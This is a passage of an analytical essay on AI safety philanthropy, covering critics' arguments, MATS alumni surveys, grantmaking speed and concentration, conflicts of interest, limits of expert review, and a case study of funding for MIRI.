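Some critics claim more broadly that concern about AI safety helped create the companies now racing to build the most powerful systems. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were worried about the dangers of advanced AI before they co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation that became MIRI, introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first major investor. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make AI safe and share its benefits widely. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful. Two of the largest funders of AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were among Anthropic's first investors.

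The usual reply is that the same people would have built AI anyway, perhaps at Google or Meta, where they would have had less freedom to put safety first. This is plausible for individual researchers, who could easily have found other jobs. It is less convincing for the companies, because each new one adds a competitor. Google had a conversational model called LaMDA in early 2022 but did not offer the public a similar chatbot until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer.

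On the other hand, the leaders of these companies may find it easier to cooperate because many of them take the danger seriously. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman and Hassabis supported him. Executives who had never worried about AI safety might not have done so. Whether this makes up for the extra competition depends largely on whether the companies slow down when it matters.

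This history is weak evidence about the effect of funding an interpretability paper or a test for deception. The founders of these companies set out to build advanced AI and gave safety as one of their reasons, so the companies weren't accidental by-products of safety research. The history is more relevant to grants that spread the idea that AI will soon be immensely powerful, because some of the people who believe this will decide to build such AI themselves.

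## Whether funding misdirects people, research agendas and public attention

A donation to AI safety research mostly pays for the time of people who might otherwise have fought malaria, worked on a more promising research question or investigated harm that AI already does. Critics say these donations misdirect talent, research and public attention, even when the funded work is good. They also suspect that donations of money made in AI lead to gentler treatment of AI companies, and that grantmakers who now spend several times as much as two years ago have stopped looking closely at what they fund.

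### What people give up to work on AI safety

One of Coefficient Giving's AI teams pays for training programmes, university groups, workshops and career advice, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that this money has a multiplier effect, because a researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety achieves nearly twice as much as they would have alone.

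Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%. This suggests that such programmes change careers. But the team surveyed mostly people already in the field, so the results don't show how many others attended the same programmes and went back to their old plans.

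The multiplier argument also leaves out what the friend would have done instead. One commenter on the essay asked why someone who has spent a decade feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes are weak evidence about the people whose experience went to waste. A donor who cares only about AI risk can ignore what public health loses, but most donors care about both.

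A third commenter guessed that about half of the people who start in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems. If so, some of them will give up a useful career for a very short one. The commenter conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. Bergal, answering a separate question about how soon powerful AI might arrive, said that newcomers often do useful work within a year.

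### Whether training programmes supply AI companies

A more serious charge is that donors pay to train people who then make AI more powerful. Kidd (2023), who helps to run the training programme MATS, listed this complaint about such programmes in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. Critics also said that the programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, and that too many newcomers were naive or deferred to others.

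The available figures on MATS alumni come from MATS itself. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and in 2025 it surveyed a wider group. It now advertises a figure for everyone who graduated before 2025.

| Figures from | Who they cover | Response rate | Working on safety | Working on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni | 46% | 49% in jobs or internships, 29% independently | 1.4% |
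| MATS (2026), 2025 survey | 123 alumni | Not given | 50–80% or more, or 83–100% | Not given |
| MATS, 2026 announcement | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Not given | 80% | Not given |

The first range for the 2025 survey comes from MATS's summary, and the second comes from its table of cohorts. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

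The 1.4% of respondents working on capabilities in the 2024 survey of MATS alumni was one person. Two more answered after MATS had closed its data, and counting them raises the share to 4.1%. About 85 alumni did not answer in time. If a tenth of them worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6%.

In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS later gave a lower ratio of safety to capabilities roles among its alumni, eight to one, based on long-term career data. The 2024 survey implies a ratio of 35 to 1, even when independent researchers are excluded. Either the survey missed many people working on capabilities, or MATS has changed how it counts them.

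It is difficult to count the alumni who work on capabilities. Those on the safety teams of AI companies generally described their work as alignment, but Kidd himself says that "all safety work is capabilities work" in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The published categories would be of little use to a donor who believes that these teams mainly help their employers sell products.

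A training programme can improve the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers without reducing risk. One defence of MATS uses a hypothetical field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. Suppose each new safety researcher reduces risk by one unit and each new capabilities researcher raises it by *k* units. The programme then reduces risk by 500 − 500*k* units, so it increases risk if *k* is above 1.

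With eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, the programme does net harm only if *k* is above 8, meaning that a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The commenter from MATS thinks that one typical new safety researcher offsets between 10 and 100 capabilities researchers, which puts *k* between 0.01 and 0.1. A typical engineer at a large AI company is unlikely to do enough harm to pass the threshold. A founder might, as the company started by Epoch AI's former staff suggests, so one unusual alumnus could matter more than the average.

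### The missing comparison group

None of these figures shows what the alumni would have done without MATS. Suppose that 80 of 100 alumni work on safety and 10 on capabilities. If 60 would have worked on safety anyway and 5 on capabilities, the programme has added 20 people to safety and 5 to capabilities. If 15 would have worked on capabilities, it has drawn 5 people away from that work.

MATS has asked participants to guess what they would have done without the programme. It reports that 24% of its winter 2023–24 group might have spent the winter on alignment research without a mentor, and 21% might have done other work at a technology company, though participants could choose more than one answer. In the 2024 survey, 78% thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme, but 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend.

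Some of the benefit may also leave other candidates worse off. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said that MATS had improved their skills and 30 that it had strengthened their CVs. Unlike better skills, a stronger CV may add nothing to what the field can do and only determine which of two capable applicants gets a job.

MATS could find out more from its own records. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. It scored applicants to its main research track, let roughly the top 600 choose mentors, and made about 120 offers in all. The people just above and just below the cut-off for the top 600 were probably very similar, so comparing their careers in 2028 would give a much better estimate. Economists made a similar comparison between winners and losers of British lottery grants. In *Impact Analyst*, a job advertisement for someone to improve its data, MATS admits that its understanding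 of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

Until then, a donor can at least ask what a programme's participants are likely to be rewarded for afterwards. Oliver Habryka, who took the critical side in the dispute over RLHF, thinks some of these programmes are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening, or to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves.

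### When a few funders choose the topics

Donors also influence what researchers study. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably be responsible for more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The organisation advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so it influences more money than it grants itself. It cited four early-career hires as evidence that generalists could do the job, but a commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

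In spring 2026, Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals so that its staff could spend more time deciding for themselves which projects were missing and recruiting founders to start them. Its examples included a scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors and technology for verifying agreements. These projects look sensible, but applicants with ideas that Coefficient had not thought of lost one way to propose them.

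The best evidence on how far money can redirect researchers comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded to calls for proposals on particular topics from the US National Institutes of Health, based on the money offered and how closely each call matched their earlier work. Scientists strongly preferred calls close to what they already did, and it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. However, the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

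A small call for AI safety proposals may mostly find people who were already interested in its topic, or who can describe their existing work in its terms. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for example, supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Manifund reports that more than 100 people applied to the fund's first round, which awarded $132,000 to eight of them, but nobody knows how many of the applicants had changed subject.

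Funders can probably redirect newcomers more easily than established researchers, because newcomers have less to give up. A medical researcher with a laboratory and 20 years of publications can't easily switch fields, but a recent graduate can choose interpretability or AI control based on which fellowship offers them a place. Funders may therefore influence the field's agenda more through training programmes than through funding calls for established researchers.

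AI safety has no equivalent of Myers's study. Funders have published many lists of topics they want to support, including one from Open Philanthropy in 2025 that covered 21 areas of technical research. To learn whether these lists change what researchers work on, someone would have to track researchers' work before and after each list came out and compare it with work on topics that funders left out.

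Concentrating funding on one approach risks having everyone make the same mistake. Suppose there are ten approaches to alignment, each with an independent 10% chance of working. Funding all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one works. If a funder instead puts all the money into one approach and triples its chance, the overall chance of success is only 30%. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd says that most of the field's resources go towards building AI systems that can safely speed up alignment research. If that plan is wrong, a large part of the field may fail together. But spreading the money evenly would also be a mistake if some approaches are hopeless.

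Different selection methods can produce very different agendas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to give $2 million to $4 million through its Freedom Track in 2026, but its recommenders' choices brought the total to $31.2 million, more than any other track received. A donor worried about uniformity might do more good by supporting a grantmaker who disagrees with Coefficient than by funding topics Coefficient already favours.

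### Whether extreme risks take attention from present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, is among the best-known critics of AI safety philanthropy. In the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she argues that a few billionaires have built a field around speculative dangers. Their money pays for student groups, fellowships and prizes, and has helped companies that claim to be making AI safe while racing to build it. Meanwhile, she writes, people are already suffering from biased systems, exploitative data work and surveillance.

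In 2023, Gebru and three colleagues argued that talk of all-powerful machines lets companies avoid responsibility. If the public sees the danger as a future AI system that acts on its own, it may focus less on the people who decide today what to build, whose data to take and how little to pay the workers who label it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the part of this charge that concerns public attention. They ran three online experiments, with plans registered in advance, on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms such as bias, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

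In three experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's present harms. Participants in all three were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that extreme risks distract the public, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and spending it on extreme risks leaves less for present harms.

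The study doesn't show what happens after years of such headlines. It also doesn't cover editors with one front page, politicians with time for one bill, or foundations with fixed budgets. A member of parliament can worry equally about biased hiring software and runaway AI but have time to question the minister about only one of them.

The evidence on budgets is patchy, but donors don't seem to be taking money away from work on AI's present harms. Good Ventures has long supported global health and farm animal welfare, so those causes are more likely to lose money to AI safety than research on biased algorithms is. But Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its giving to both causes this year.

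Other foundations pay for work on AI's present effects. In 2025, ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects such as democracy, education and work. Money made from AI also funds some of this work. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund made its first commitment to research on workers, and Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation's programmes cover AI's effects on young people and the economy.

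Critics can still point out that Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A graduate student who would be happy studying either present harms or AI safety will find more fellowships in AI safety. That could weaken research on present harms even if its funding doesn't fall.

Government priorities provide some evidence for Gebru's side. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Donors had encouraged governments to take such risks seriously. But the government had its own reasons to emphasise national security, so it's hard to know how much donors influenced the change.

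Even if funding AI safety does draw attention away from present harms, a donation is counterproductive on that account only if the neglect raises the risk that the donor wants to reduce. It could, because regulators who learn to inspect hiring software may later be better at inspecting more dangerous systems, and laws that make companies liable for today's harms may also make them more careful about tomorrow's. Donors worried about catastrophe therefore have their own reason to support some of the work that Gebru wants.

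### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Many of the largest new donors will owe their wealth to AI companies. A charity that hopes for a gift from Anthropic's employees may hesitate to publish a harsh report on Anthropic, even if nobody threatens it. Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges and little of the money can move before 2027, so charities have a reason to avoid harsh criticism long before they receive anything.

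Medical research gives reason to worry that funders can influence findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach conclusions in its favour. The closest parallel in AI safety is a company paying for tests of its own model. An employee who donates but has no control over the research has a weaker conflict of interest, but still has one if they own millions of dollars in company shares.

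There is no comparable study of AI safety, and one prominent donor's priorities could conflict with his financial interests. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, but according to Manifund his priorities as a donor include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. These could all reduce the value of an AI company.

Funders have chosen different safeguards. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funds. Coefficient by default gives its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund cites the charity as saying that it may receive investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

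This policy removes the most obvious conflict, but Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for years. If the shares replace cash it would otherwise have given the charity, Coefficient still saves money when they rise in value. The policy would work better if Coefficient decided on its cash grants to the charity without counting the shares.

The policy also does not cover personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI, now works at Anthropic, where his wife Daniela Amodei is president. Astralis's rule is simpler and easier for outsiders to trust, but if every charity adopted it, Anthropic's employees could fund almost no AI safety research.

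It seems best for the rule to depend on the kind of work a group does. A charity that audits AI companies, or advises governments on how to regulate them, relies on its reputation for independence and has good reason to copy Astralis. A group that proves theorems about corrigibility takes less of a risk by accepting an Anthropic engineer's money, especially if the gift is irrevocable and covers several years.

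Companies that fund safety research can also lose interest in it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023. It named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down. A charity that had adapted its research to please the companies would now need another funder.

Donors without a stake in AI companies can discourage criticism too. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant to an alignment researcher over public statements it found "objectionable" and "contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds also says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Donors are entitled to such standards, but a researcher with only three or four possible funders may become cautious about saying anything controversial.

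### Whether faster grants mean worse grants

Grantmakers are also moving much faster. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and simplified its approvals. Most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It also encourages trusted charities to request more money, including for computing power and higher salaries.

Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, is establishing an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after their first conversation about the project. That is enough time to confirm that Tsimerman is a good mathematician, but it's harder to judge so quickly whether he can run an institute, whether its members will choose useful problems, and whether they would otherwise have done something better.

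Coefficient Giving defends making grants quickly by citing its shortage of staff and how soon transformative AI may arrive. Its recruiting post said that hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars in an account for another year. If so, the alternative to a quick grant is often no grant, rather than a more careful one.

A simple calculation shows when a longer investigation is worthwhile. Let a good grant be worth 1, and let *w* be the share of that value lost by waiting for the extra checks. Let *q* be the probability that the checks reveal a bad grant, *h* the harm that the bad grant would have done, and *a* the value of spending the money on something else. The checks are worth making if

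*q*(*a* + *h*) > (1 − *q*)*w*.

Suppose that three more months of checking would reduce a good grant's value by 5%, and that the next-best use of the money is worth 70% as much as a good grant. If a bad grant would only waste the money (*h* = 0), the checks are worthwhile when they would reveal a bad grant more than about 7% of the time. If a bad grant would do as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is about 3%. Counting the other grants that staff could have examined in those three months would raise both thresholds.

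Funding quickly is therefore easiest to defend when a failure would only waste money and the funder can stop paying. Tsimerman's grant partly meets these conditions, because Coefficient describes the $10 million as an initial grant. Funding quickly is harder to defend for a new AI company, a national advisory body or a large public campaign, where a bad start can do damage that a later investigation won't undo.

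There is little direct evidence that fast growth lowers standards. SFF's main round reached $63 million, more than double its own highest estimate of $28 million, in the year it first ran a round for two funders. The head of the organisation that runs the process admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that some applications evaluators had recommended did not go forward. This shows that a grantmaker can struggle with a larger and more complicated round, but not that the projects it funded were worse.

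BlueDot Impact has grown even faster, from 6 employees to 20 in six months, and its CEO plans to reach about 50 within a year. It decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. With an average grant of about $7,000, a few mistakes would cost little, and a long investigation could easily cost more than the grant. But in September 2026 BlueDot also took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers, whose grants can reach $200,000. Someone who leaves a secure job because of a hasty grant decision may lose more than the donor.

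## What can be known about a research organisation's results

A charity that distributes bednets can find out whether they save lives. Researchers randomly choose which villages get nets this year and which get them next year, then compare how many children die of malaria in each group. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in deaths probably comes from the nets. A donor can use the result to estimate what another $100,000 of nets would achieve.

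AI safety research has no trial to show whether it works. A research charity may be trying to prevent an event that has never happened, and it relies on other people to use its ideas. If its work makes a catastrophe more likely, that harm may be as hard to detect as a benefit would be.

### Why results are hard to observe

Suppose a charity cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 10% to 9%, which would be an extraordinary achievement. If no catastrophe happens, that would be almost no evidence that the charity helped, because the chance of avoiding one was 91% with its work and 90% without it. A catastrophe would be slightly stronger evidence that the charity hadn't helped, since the chance of one was 9% with its work and 10% without it, but people might not survive to assess that evidence.

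Donors therefore have to look at earlier results, such as a new training method or a law. These can also take years, and no one can fully test a method for overseeing very powerful AI until such AI exists.

Several organisations usually contribute to a good result. Suppose one charity designs a safety test, another persuades a regulator to require it, and a company's engineers fix the fault the test reveals. If all three steps were necessary, each organisation can truthfully claim that the fault would have remained without its work. A donor who adds up the claims in the three annual reports will count one repair three times.

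A control group would only partly help. A comparison of accepted and rejected applicants, like the one in the British lottery study, might show that a grant led to more papers or more staff. It wouldn't show whether the papers made AI safer, and rejected applicants might also benefit from research that the successful ones published.

### What fifty grants can show

Research projects also vary greatly in value. If one project in 50 produces nearly all the benefit, even a good grantmaker will have a long list of failures. Some grantmakers practise hits-based giving, in which they fund many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few great successes will outweigh the failures. This approach makes their results very hard to judge.

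Two funds might each make 50 grants, one with a 2% chance of success per grant and the other with a 4% chance, so the second is twice as good. If *s* is the chance that a grant succeeds and the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance of no successes in *n* grants is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, which is 36% for the worse fund and 13% for the better one. The table shows the chances of other records.

| Successes in 50 grants | Chance with a 2% rate | Chance with a 4% rate | What the record favours |
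|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 13% | The worse fund, by 2.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | The worse fund, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 28% | The better fund, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 6% | 18% | The better fund, by 3 to 1 |

If a donor starts out thinking a fund is equally likely to be the better or the worse one, an empty record raises the chance that it is the worse one to about 74%, so dropping it would be a mistake about one time in four. It would take an empty record of about 145 grants to favour the worse fund by 20 to 1, and few AI safety funds make that many grants under the same managers.

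The calculation also overstates how much donors can learn from past results, because it assumes that everyone can recognise a success. If the best project takes ten years to prove its value, the grants of the last ten years provide very little evidence.

A change of staff leaves even less of a track record to judge. According to Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds*, the evaluator examined the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it. The evaluator does not extend that conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new full-time managers and a slightly different remit. It hopes to evaluate the new fund once there is a record to review, probably in early 2027.

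The fund will then be less than a year old. If it has made 25 grants and none has succeeded, that outcome would be only 1.7 times as likely with a 2% success rate as with a 4% rate. By then an evaluator could learn a good deal about how the managers reason, but hardly anything about how well they choose grants that succeed.

### Substitutes for results

Donors and grantmakers can't see the final result of research, so they judge its value by other signs. All of these signs carry some information, but a charity that knows about them can score better on them without doing better work.

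Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but they are weak evidence that it reduced any risk. A researcher can get more citations by choosing a fashionable topic, splitting one result into several papers or trading citations with friends, which is easy in a field where many people attended the same few training programmes. Citations also miss confidential work. MIRI keeps most of its research private by default and has warned that its published papers are unrepresentative of the rest.

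Expert reviewers can tell whether a proof is correct or an experiment is well designed, which citation counts don't measure. But a charity can send them only its best papers, or suggest reviewers who already share its assumptions. A reviewer may also dislike good work because it competes with their own approach.

It is more impressive when a company or regulator adopts a charity's work, because someone outside the charity has decided that it is useful. For example, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $63,000 grant from the charity evaluator's fund to the EvalEval Coalition, whose members had built a standard format for recording the results of AI tests. At present the same model can get different scores on the same test because nobody recorded the conditions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted the format.

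That is good evidence that the format works, but not that it will lead anyone to make a safer decision. Companies and governments also adopt things for reasons other than safety. A company will readily use a safety test that its models always pass, and it has a commercial motive to adopt any method that makes its products more useful, as happened with RLHF. A charity that wants its work adopted can make it less demanding.

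A programme can track its former trainees' careers, but as with MATS, this doesn't show what they would have done without the programme. It can also improve its figures by admitting applicants who had already decided to work on safety.

Several good signs are more convincing if they come from independent people. If a charity's funder also advises the regulator that adopted its work, and its reviewers once worked there, then the funding, the adoption and the favourable reviews may all rest on one shared opinion.

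### Whether experts can pick good research

The best evidence on expert judgement comes from medicine. Panels of scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly funds applications in order of score.

Two economists compared these scores with the later results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants scored by the same kind of panel in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution so that panels would get no credit for recognising an applicant's reputation. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a later paper on how to fund science, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents. Because this difference remained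 after the adjustments, the panels had evidently identified merits or weaknesses in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. How well an application did seemed to depend more on which reviewer received it than on the research it proposed.

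Discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but not between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It was 0.08 for individual reviewers before they met. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. The frequent agreement among AI safety grantmakers, who talk to one another constantly, should therefore not be very reassuring.

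The two findings are compatible, because a signal can be real and still too weak to help with a single decision. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) examined the 102,740 grants in the economists' data that had scored in the best 20%. Each percentile point of improvement went with about ten more citations, an effect that is unmistakable in a sample that large. But the ranking accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the grants' productivity.

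*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the scores' predictive power was confined to the top 2%. Across the whole top 20%, the AUC was 0.54. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of one more productive and one less productive grant, the scores would give the right order 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded every application that Pier and colleagues gave their reviewers, some at once and the others after revision. The economists' sample also left out rejected applications. Experts may be fairly good at recognising a hopeless project, and neither study shows otherwise. But they find it difficult to choose among respectable projects, which is what a grantmaker has to do once the weak applications are gone.

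Reviewers for other funders also often disagree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to examine whether disagreement was related to reviewers' experience and expertise, how similar the reviewers were, and how deeply they examined each application. Most of the effects were small, so a funder probably can't fix the problem just by inviting different reviewers.

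More reviewers would help. Suppose 30% of the variation in single reviewers' scores comes from the quality of the proposals and the rest from the reviewers. If *k* reviewers score each proposal independently, quality accounts for 0.3*k* / (1 + 0.3(*k* − 1)) of the variation in their average score. That is 46% with two reviewers, 56% with three and 81% with ten. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Those two people usually know much more about the applicant than an NIH reviewer does, but their judgements are not independent, because one is responding to the other's case.

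Experts in the medical studies also had an easier task than experts in AI safety do. NIH panels work in established fields, and the economists only tested whether the panels could predict citations and patents. An AI safety grantmaker has to predict whether research will lower the risk from AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### The case of MIRI

MIRI has received more public scrutiny than most AI safety charities, and its history shows how little that scrutiny can establish. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy statement, the original aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that the theory was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Someone who donated in 2001 was therefore funding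 an attempt to build smarter-than-human AI, and MIRI now wants governments to stop such attempts.

The best-known criticism is Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). At the time, Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him to assess the institute. The institute was trying to work out what goals to give an extremely powerful AI so that it would be "Friendly". Karnofsky thought that even if the institute built such a system, and 100 of the world's most able people had checked the argument for its safety, the chance of disaster would be over 90%. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

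His second objection was that the institute's work might increase the risk of human extinction. He distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would carry out the plan itself. Karnofsky believed that advanced AI could work as a tool and that this would be much safer. The institute assumed that such AI would be an agent and developed theory for building one, so he feared it was steering people towards the more dangerous design. He concluded that any effect the work had on the risk would be to increase it, though he thought no effect was far more likely.

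Karnofsky also had doubts about the institute itself, because it had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals to measure it against. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He suggested that withholding donations would probably do more for the institute's mission than making them, partly because it would give the institute a reason to improve. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, replied that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly.

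Fourteen years later, the worry about agents looks half right. Agents did turn out to be dangerous, as Hugging Face found, but companies built them because customers want AI that does the work rather than describing it. Nothing suggests that the companies needed the institute's encouragement. Karnofsky described how the research could do harm but didn't show that developers would pay attention to the research.

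One of his remedies was for the institute to test itself by producing harmless innovations, preferably commercial ones, whose value anybody could recognise. But a safety charity that proves its competence with a marketable AI invention may also speed up the development of AI capabilities.

Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he met had instead argued that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make the institute the best charity. He rejected this argument. Among other problems, it makes evaluation pointless, because no disappointing result can reduce the chance of success to zero.

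By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to the institute, now called MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its strongest recent results. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, examined them, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, a member of staff, spent about 100 hours on the review.

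The reviewers found the work competent but mostly unremarkable. In total, it was roughly what a bright graduate student might produce alone in one to three years. One paper impressed its reviewer, however. The advisers also largely agreed that this kind of theory would be of little use if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which now looks quite likely.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. But then no review of a reasonable length could count against MIRI, and a funder can't accept that argument from every applicant.

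Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a grant of $3 million over two years. It doubted its own assessment of the research because very few people were qualified to judge the work. It also valued MIRI's early efforts to draw attention to the alignment problem. It chose the amount partly because of the signal it would send to others, and warned that it was unlikely to continue its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

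Open Philanthropy received that case within about a year, largely from one person. In 2017 an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety gave it a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. This was one of the five results from 2016, but no outside academic had assessed it then because MIRI had wanted it kept confidential. Most of the advisers remained sceptical, but Open Philanthropy thought it now had much stronger reason to think the research might prove extremely valuable, and gave $3.75 million.

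A later small grant, described in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018), paid stipends so that programmers could leave their jobs and study safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives the same explanation for the next grant, of which Good Ventures paid $6.24 million.

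| Year | Grant to MIRI | Main reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, offset by other benefits |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very positive review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Cost of a retraining programme |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Committee's combined judgements |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | Committee's combined judgements |

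These grants total about $14.8 million. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. MIRI's annual spending had risen from about $2 million at the time of the first review to over $7.4 million.

The last of these grants came in February 2020. That December, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". The programme had looked for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than current machine learning. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He couldn't tell whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

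The sceptics of 2016 and the enthusiast of 2017 had all judged MIRI's older mathematical theory, so the failure of a newer, more practical programme, which MIRI kept mostly secret, does not show which of them was right. Open Philanthropy had good evidence about one line of research and ended up funding a good deal of another. This is a common risk of general support, which leaves a charity free to change its plans.

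MIRI changed its priorities again in 2023 and now puts policy and public communication ahead of research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it did so because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a note to the strategy statement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that it should hire more people for empirical work.

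On this record, the money that went into the 2017 programme looks mostly wasted rather than harmful. Failed research can be useful because it shows others what not to try, but they can't learn much if the details are secret. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure plainly while its largest funder was still funding the organisation. A charity that never admits a failure will look better to donors, even though it may be worse.

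Nobody yet knows whether MIRI as a whole has reduced the risk. It may have done more good by persuading people to take the danger seriously than by proving theorems. It may also have helped to inspire the companies it now wants to stop, for the reasons given earlier. A reviewer who studied five of its papers would have learned nothing about either effect.

### When research appears to have worked

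Favourable stories need the same treatment. Two from 2026 are better documented than most.

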